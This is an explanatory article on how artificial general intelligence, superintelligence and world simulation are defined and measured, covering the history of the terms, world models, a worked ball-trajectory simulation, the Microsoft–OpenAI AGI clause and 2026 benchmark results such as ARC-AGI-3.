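# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the simulation of physical worlds

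## What do "general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "simulating a world" refer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all of those tasks. Researchers disagree about which humans and which tasks should set the standard. Simulating a world, by contrast, means modelling some part of reality, such as a bridge, a storm or a galaxy, to find out how it would behave without experimenting on the real thing.

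People often confuse the three quantities involved in "general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "simulating a world", reasoning that a clever enough machine could simulate a whole world, perhaps a whole universe. Whether that follows depends on what each term measures.

### Generality, performance and fidelity

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn. Performance is how well it does any one of them, usually compared with people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading progress towards AGI, uses these as the two axes of a grid. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The rows range from "No AI" to "Superhuman", including "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) and "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult). Fidelity is how closely, and at what level of detail,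 a simulation matches the thing it represents.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), the science journalist George Musser argued that level of intelligence is a separate dimension from generality. His example was a pocket calculator, which multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but does almost nothing else. Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "No AI", but this is a choice of terminology, and nobody disputes that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic.

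The early language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, had the opposite profile. They would attempt almost anything a user could put into words, but did much of it badly. Morris and colleagues judged in 2023 that ChatGPT and its rivals were "Competent" at short essays and simple code but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Overall that made them "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for a general system. Systems can be very uneven within a single level, though. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, found a "jagged" profile, with good results where stored knowledge helps and very poor ones for long-term memory.

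A weather code simulates the atmosphere with high fidelity but has no general intelligence. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each box, and applies the equations of moving air and heat to calculate the values a few minutes later. It repeats this step many times. The results match the real atmosphere closely in the respects that matter to forecasters, but the code leaves out nearly everything else about the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and gives atmospheric models as an example. The code cannot write a description of the rain it computes, and it cannot learn to write one.

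Humans have general intelligence but cannot run a weather forecast in their heads. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, wrote in 1971 that "nobody in his head imagines all the world, government or country". People think with a few selected concepts and the relationships between them.

### Where the terms come from

The idea of a machine beyond human intelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in the series *Advances in Computers*, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is superintelligence in the present sense, because it specifies both a level of performance ("far surpass") and breadth ("all"). The definition does not mention simulation. Good thought such a machine would design still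 better machines, an idea that became known as the intelligence explosion, and would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He was mainly worried about an arms race between states with automated factories. His definition covers machines that match or surpass the human brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a remark about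 minds in general. Gubrud was concerned with whether a machine could replace people at practical tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, not with whether it was conscious.

Gubrud also expected machines to remain at the human level only briefly. He argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculators and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. The term AGI was therefore linked to superhuman ability from its first known use.

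The AI researcher Shane Legg came up with the same term independently a few years later, as Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. They asked friends for a better one, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002, while Burnell and colleagues put it in 2001. Goertzel learned about Gubrud's paper only later.

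Goertzel liked the term's echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Goertzel also had doubts about the word "general", since every real system is better at some problems than others, and he later proposed a formal measure of generality separate from degree of intelligence.

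The book's description of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. It sets no human benchmark, so a system could be an AGI and still be worse than most people at most things. Usage has since shifted towards much more capable systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what Agüera y Arcas would call ASI.

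The idea of a "world model" has separate origins in psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that people think by modelling: they translate outside events into symbols, reason from those symbols to others, and translate the results back into predictions or actions. An engineer can therefore find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it and sending one across. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Craik thought machines could also model the world, and gave the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies and give the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea but works in the same way in the essential respects. Craik also warned that any such model must break down at some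 point because it differs from what it imitates.

Computer scientists turned this into a design. Around 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats this as an early formulation of the idea. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made the phrase popular with a paper also titled *World Models*. Their agent had three parts. The first compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers (32 in the racing game). The second used that list and the agent's action to estimate the probabilities of possible next lists. The third, a small controller with only 867 adjustable values in the racing game, chose what to do.

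The predictions helped a great deal. In the racing game, where an average of 900 points counts as solving the task, the agent averaged 632 when the controller received only the compressed frame. When the controller also received the predictor's internal state, the agent averaged 906 and drove much more steadily. Ha and Schmidhuber also used the predictor as a training environment. For a game in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained a controller entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game, then moved it to the real one.

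That double use is one reason the term is now hard to define. According to the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), researchers do not agree on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

### Three ways to simulate a thrown ball

Suppose someone throws a ball across a room towards a wall 4 metres away. The ball leaves the hand 1.5 metres above the floor, moving forward at 5 metres per second and upward at 3 metres per second. "Simulating" this throw can mean at least three things.

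**Internal prediction** is the kind of simulation that lets a person catch a ball. Something in the catcher's brain anticipates where the ball will be and when. Ha and Schmidhuber use the example of a baseball batter, who has to commit to a swing in less time than visual signals take to reach the brain. This kind of simulation produces an expectation good enough to act on, but the catcher could not tell anyone the ball's speed and probably has no expectation about a lamp in the corner of the room.

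A **generated environment** is a simulated world that a user can watch and interact with. For example, a generative world model trained on large amounts of video can produce frame after frame of a ball crossing a room, and the following frames change if the user steps into the ball's path. The ball may look convincing even if the system has no number that a user could read off as its speed. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers on such systems and found only 6 that let a user query the state of objects or the physical parameters while the system runs. They say that current world models sample from the visual patterns in their training data and do not solve physical laws. An ordinary video game also offers an environment to act in, but it usually draws its pictures from positions and speeds that the program tracks.

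**Computation from physical laws.** This produces a table of numbers. The program stores the ball's position and velocity and applies a rule for getting from one instant to the next. Write *x* for the distance travelled, *y* for the height, *u* for the forward speed, *v* for the upward speed, *g* for the pull of gravity (9.8 metres per second, every second) and *d* for the length of a time step. Ignoring the air, the rule is:

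- new *x* = *x* + *u* × *d*
- new *y* = *y* + *v* × *d*
- new *v* = *v* − *g* × *d*

With steps of a hundredth of a second, the ball reaches the wall after 80 steps, at a height of 0.80 metres. The exact answer from school physics is 0.76 metres. The results differ because the rule treats the speed as constant within each step, and with steps ten times shorter the result is 0.77. Anyone can stop the run, read out the state, and repeat it with one thing changed. Changing 9.8 to 1.6 gives the same throw on the Moon, where the ball meets the wall about 3.4 metres up. In most rooms the ball would hit the ceiling first, but the program has no ceiling because its rules don't include one.

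A simulator in the strict sense is a system of this last kind, which computes successive states from stated rules, so its states can be read out and its runs repeated. Researchers also use the word more loosely. The Shanghai team describe an influential classification by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which divides world models into renderers (which generate pixels), simulators (which predict how states change) and planners (which propose actions). A learned model can predict states without stated rules, so Li's "simulators" include systems that are not simulators in the strict sense. The Shanghai team also object that the classification sorts models by their outputs, when a single internal model might produce all of them. The objection is reasonable, since Ha and Schmidhuber's agent already used one predictor both to anticipate and to generate. But when someone says that an AI "simulates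 the world", it still matters which output they mean.

### Operations, FLOP and computability

The thrown ball also shows how to count computing work. An operation is one basic computing step, such as adding or comparing two whole numbers. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Each time step above takes three multiplications and three additions or subtractions, or 6 FLOP in total, so the 80-step run takes 480 FLOP and the finer run takes 4,800. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of FLOP a machine performs each second. A laptop can perform many billions of FLOP/s, so it can compute either version of the throw in a tiny fraction of a second.

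In this example, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the work. Adding detail can take far more. Air resistance and spin would need a few extra lines of code, but a tennis ball contains more than 10^24 atoms (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), each with its own position and velocity. Even at one FLOP per atom, following them all would take more than 10^24 FLOP for a single time step, before calculating any of the forces between them.

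Something is computable if some program can work it out in a finite number of steps, however many. The throw is computable. So is perfect play in chess, since a program could in principle examine every possible game, although no existing machine could finish the job. Some well-defined problems are not computable, no matter how much hardware is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop.

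Whether a universe can be simulated depends on whether its laws are computable and whether anyone could perform the FLOP required. The Shanghai team include the limit on computation in their definition of a world model, which they describe as a compression of how the physical world changes, made with finite computing resources. They include it because, they argue, engineered systems cannot replicate the full complexity of nature.

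Others expect these limits to shrink. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) forecasts a "General World Simulator", a digital universe that could run on any physical laws its users chose, and predicts that building world models and understanding intelligence will become one project. If Craik was right that internal prediction is a large part of thinking, a general intelligence would presumably need plenty of it. But catching a ball takes far less detailed prediction than simulating its atoms, and the tide predictor produced accurate simulations with no intelligence at all. Would an AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks, or far exceeded them at nearly all, thereby be able to compute a physical world, even a universe, from its laws?

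## What counts as artificial general intelligence?

Whether AGI would bring the power to simulate a universe depends partly on what a system must do to count as AGI. OpenAI officially defines AGI by economically valuable work. Other researchers compare a system's abilities with a person's, one at a time, or grade the system on a scale. François Chollet, a computer scientist, looks at how efficiently a system learns. For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the meaning of the term because of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

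### Economic value

The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has practical appeal, since most people will notice AI mainly through its effect on jobs. It also sets a fairly high bar, because the systems have to do better than people, not just match them.

The definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for directly. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they admit that both can earn money indirectly, through films or good management. They also object that a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it, so legal or social obstacles could stop a fully capable machine from counting.

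The Charter is also unclear about physical work. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, but a system without a body can't do them. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since the Charter was written in 2018.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The two definitions are not equivalent, since a system could be smarter than nearly everyone and still do little of the economy's work because it has no hands.

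### Matching a person

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long described AGI as a machine that can do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", in Morris and colleagues' wording. Legg now calls this "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from "full AGI", which could also match the achievements of exceptional people. "Cognitive" excludes physical tasks and "typically" keeps the standard modest, but the definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

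Other definitions are much more demanding. One of the sample definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", which many people would call superintelligence.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI more specifically, as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each counts for 10%, and only a total of 100% signifies AGI. It excludes motor skills and touch because the aim is to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs.

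The standard is an individual's abilities, not the pooled expertise of every educated person. Many graduates would presumably still score below 100%, since one percentage point depends on rhythm and another on musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents someone "highly proficient" across everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. They also acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many and that their example tests are specific to English.

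Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would take the same tests under the same conditions. They list ten faculties, including learning, memory, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They set no pass mark, so the result is a profile showing what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

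The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines AGI as any flexible, general intelligence that is at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human one. He also proposed five tasks for judging success: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, producing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Cooking needs a body, but *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus later co-authored, leaves out physical skills.

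### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues argue for measuring progress towards AGI in levels, like the numbered levels of automation for self-driving cars, rather than against a single threshold. Here is their full grid, with examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | People doing tasks through a computer platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
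| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models for short essays and simple code | "Competent AGI": none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": none in 2023 |
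| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | "Artificial superintelligence": none in 2023 |

A general system has to reach the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, and may do better on some. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes "Competent AGI" more demanding than it sounds. A system that reached the median of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks would have a broader range than any single person, since nobody matches the median trained accountant, translator, radiologist and chess player all at once.

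The grid also shows how far apart the other definitions are. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg's definition best fits "Competent AGI", while the Charter's fits "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGIs because they could discuss and attempt a wide range of things, a standard that corresponds only to "Emerging AGI" on the grid.

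The framework lacks a test. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and they hesitate to say what percentage of them a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the grid has six rows for performance but treats generality as a yes-or-no matter. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

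### Learning new skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Chollet rejects performance as the measure because developers can get high performance on almost any known task with enough training data or hand-written rules, so a high score may reflect their preparation more than the system's intelligence.

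This definition leaves out how much the system can already do, and it makes intelligence a matter of degree with no natural point at which AGI begins. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test the idea with abstract puzzles that people find easy and that memorisation doesn't help with. The puzzles are deliberately varied, which weakens the objection from critics that they may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. It would also be odd for a general intelligence to fail at things most people manage without training.

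Murray Shanahan's definition also depends on learning but keeps the human standard. He defines an AGI as an unspecialised system that can learn as wide a variety of tasks as a person can. The Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of success across all computable tasks, uses no human standard.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system could do most office work well, including writing reports, keeping accounts, answering customers and fixing spreadsheets. It could follow new instructions during a session, but it would lose everything it learned when the session ended, and it would have no body.

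| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | It handles a wide range of subjects and tasks |
| Levels of AGI | "Emerging" at least, perhaps "Competent" | Whether learning that lasts one session is enough |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | Much valuable work is physical, and working "well" is not the same as outperforming people |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | People can typically remember what they learned yesterday |
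| *A Definition of AGI* | No | It gets 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories, so it cannot exceed 90% |
| Shanahan | Probably not | It cannot build up a skill that takes longer than a session to learn |
| Chollet | Unknown | The description covers what it can do, not how efficiently it learns |
| Marcus | No | It cannot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen |

The main obstacle to counting as artificial general intelligence is the missing memory. Having no body rules a system out only under Marcus's tasks, and possibly under the Charter's definition.

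The office system is hardest to classify under the Levels framework. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills a key prerequisite for generality, which counts against the system. But they classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging AGI, and *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4, a model from that year, 0% for long-term memory storage, so the lowest general level can't require lasting memory. For the "Competent" level, they offer two rules that conflict in this case. A system is disqualified if it can't do even one task that people typically can, but it doesn't have to pass every task in a benchmark. I think being unable to remember anything overnight is too large a gap to excuse as one failed task, but the framework allows the opposite view.

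An engineer could give the system a notebook, a file that it updates at the end of each session and reads at the start of the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge what it can do rather than how it does it, so the notebook could greatly improve its memory score. *A Definition of AGI* treats comparable workarounds, such as very long inputs and document search, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. The objection is partly practical, because long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If a notebook did scale that far, it would be hard to see what was still missing, since people keep notebooks too.

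### What makes a definition good

Morris and colleagues derive six principles from nine earlier definitions. A definition of AGI should:

- concern what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious
- cover both generality and performance
- require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones
- depend on what a system could do, without requiring anyone to deploy it
- use realistic tasks that people value
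- describe stages along the way, not just an endpoint

These are principles for researchers who want to track progress. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, instead asks which definitions would let independent people reach the same verdict if a regulator or a court had to rule on whether a system was AGI.

Aguilera Briones scores definitions on five criteria. A definition is testable if independent people could run a test and reproduce its result. It is general if it requires breadth, either across a range of areas fixed in advance or on tasks the system was not prepared for. On autonomy, a definition scores well if it states clearly whether the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts, regardless of which it requires, and badly if it leaves this open. The comparison criterion measures how precisely the definition specifies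 the person or standard to beat, and the stability criterion measures whether results stay comparable over time.

| Family, and the example scored | Testable | General | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks (a composite) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
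| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human test profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A further position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, scores low on testability, and the other criteria don't apply to it.

No family of definitions gets the top mark on every criterion. The families that make it easiest to announce that AGI has arrived are also the vaguest about whom the machine has to outperform. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, devised the criteria and gave the scores, and concedes that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree. The lowest-scoring example is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common formulations, so its marks do not apply to any particular author's definition. A "High" for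 testability means only that people can repeat the test. A memory test designed for humans, for example, may still measure something else in a machine.

The paper's most useful example is the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, this claim could hold only under the first family in the table. *A Definition of AGI* also compares AI with a well-educated adult but reaches the opposite conclusion, because it requires AI to match the adult across the whole range of abilities, not just outperform them at many tasks. More test results would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which standard to apply.

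Aguilera Briones therefore adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows why those questions matter.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and some of the rights it received in return depended on OpenAI not having reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it a possible way to end or change those rights. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

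The companies also reportedly defined AGI in financial terms, as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The figure comes from press reports, not from a published contract. *A Definition of AGI* rejects this standard because the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. The imaginary office system could meet the standard if enough companies subscribed, while a far more capable system could fall short because a competitor undercut its price.

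A new agreement in October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2025), the company would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Quite a lot depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to OpenAI's models, lasted until AGI.
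- OpenAI's revenue-share payments lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 regardless, and included models built after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had reasons to want an early verdict, and Microsoft a late one. The announcement did not define AGI, so the public couldn't learn from it what the panel would verify.

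The arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2026 the companies replaced the main AGI conditions with dates and a cap. According to OpenAI, its revenue-share payments now continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads this as the end of the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has a role. OpenAI's statement of principles still describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

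### Does the vagueness matter?

Researchers may not need an exact definition of AGI yet, or may not need one for most purposes. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares reaching AGI with driving to the Bay Area. Someone who starts far away can head in the right direction without choosing an address, because the route to any address there is much the same for most of the journey. Researchers can likewise work on more general AI, or on its dangers, without agreeing on exactly what would count as AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts this for safety research, which deals with how systems behave, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

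The reply is that a precise definition does matter once systems get close to AGI. A contract that ends "at AGI" needs a yes or a no, and so would a law that applied only to AGI. Small differences between definitions can then change the answer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would already count the office system as AGI, but under *A Definition of AGI* it would fall short until someone fixed its memory.

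I think both points are right, and they apply to different uses of the word. "AGI" works well enough as a rough name for a direction of research. It worked so badly as a trigger for payments that two companies with strong incentives to define it rewrote the terms twice in seven years and ended up using calendar dates.

### Do any of these definitions require simulating a physical world?

The Charter, Legg's minimal AGI, the Levels framework, Chollet's definition and the reported profit threshold don't mention the simulation of physical worlds, and it is not one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list.

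*A Definition of AGI* comes closest to requiring a system to simulate the physical world. One of its commonsense questions asks what will probably happen to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Other tasks are to judge whether the events in a short video are physically plausible and to generate short videos, such as one of somebody typing. Hendrycks and colleagues connect the plausibility task with Meta's research on world models, and the test of spatial memory with the aims of World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company. These tasks call for expectations about how objects behave, or for convincing pictures of them, but none requires a system to calculate the successive states of a world from physical laws.

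Some definitions might require the ability to *use* a simulator. Weather forecasting is economically valuable work, and a system that took over a forecaster's job would have to run the forecasting software and interpret its results.

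## How is general intelligence measured, and how do the AI systems of 2026 score?

Some researchers measure general intelligence in AI with the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Others test how well it learns an unfamiliar game, or whether it can do work that people have been paid to do. The results for 2026 vary widely. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar games but matched human professionals on only about a fifth of a set of freelance projects.

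### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* assigns ten points to each of its ten domains and divides those points among narrower abilities. In general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth two points each. A tester sets tasks for each ability, awards the points and adds them up.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
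|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a text, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a user's preferences later | 0 | 0 |
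| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, spotting what is wrong in them | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It did not improve on speed or on either kind of long-term memory.

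The method has no official question set, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers. Anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, but two testers could choose different questions and get different totals.

The project website for *A Definition of AGI* lists totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best-known AGI score, 57%, is GPT-5's. That model was already a year old when Astra came out, so it would be a mistake to quote the score as the state of AI in late 2026.

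### What an average can hide

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81%. A system that scores 81% in all ten domains has the same mean, even though the first system fails completely in one of them.

The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. The even system still gets 81%, but the uneven one gets 0%, because a score of zero makes the product zero.

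Which average is better depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it often can't, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs lasting memory. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

- Raise every score to the power *p*.
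- Take the ordinary average of the results.
- Raise that average to the power 1/*p*.

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. As *p* falls, the score barely changes for a system with even abilities but drops by most of its value for one with a serious gap.

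Here are Fourati's results, along with what the same formula gives for the imaginary system with nine scores of 90%.

| Average used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% | 81% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 73% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Whole range** | **7%** | **24%** | **34%** |

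GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's arithmetic mean is one point higher than the total in the table of domains.)

GPT-5 and the imaginary system each have a zero, so their geometric means should be 0%. They come out at 16% and 23% because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, described as a minimal detectable competence. The published figures fit a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its overall score about 36%. No memory test could distinguish those two floors, so the 24% does not precisely measure how close GPT-5 came to AGI, though it does show that GPT-5's ordinary average concealed a severe weakness.

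Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, because a different benchmark could favour the higher one.

Another problem with a plain geometric mean is that a zero on any one ability makes the whole score zero. A person with profound amnesia may reason and converse normally but be unable to form new lasting memories. That person would score zero for general intelligence.

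### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's protocol does not combine scores across faculties, so it does not have to choose between averages. Burnell and colleagues would test ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several basic faculties.

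The system first attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning the developers keep them private so that no system can have seen the answers in training. They should also vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The human sample then does the same tasks, and the profile records what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

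That percentage differs from a test score. If most adults answer 95% of everyday-knowledge questions correctly, a system that answers 90% correctly is below the human median. A score of 40% on a very hard reasoning test, however, might put it above nearly everyone. The imaginary system's nine scores of 90% would therefore be hard to interpret until people had taken the same tests.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any one faculty to struggle with some real-world work. They say a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that. They also want every profile to show the uncertainty in its scores, because a badly worded prompt can lower a score, a test may measure something other than the faculty it was meant to, and the same model can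 give very different answers when it repeats a task.

The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. According to the paper, existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them. DeepMind is working with academic researchers on private replacements. Until those exist, the protocol is a plan for measuring AGI and cannot show how close any current model is to it.

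### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games from ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

A player's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both whether they finish and how many actions they need. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People have solved every game in the set, but not everyone solves all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

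AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both scores are for the same model on the same private games, but they used different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, the Provider Adapter, kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older parts of a long session so the model could still use them.

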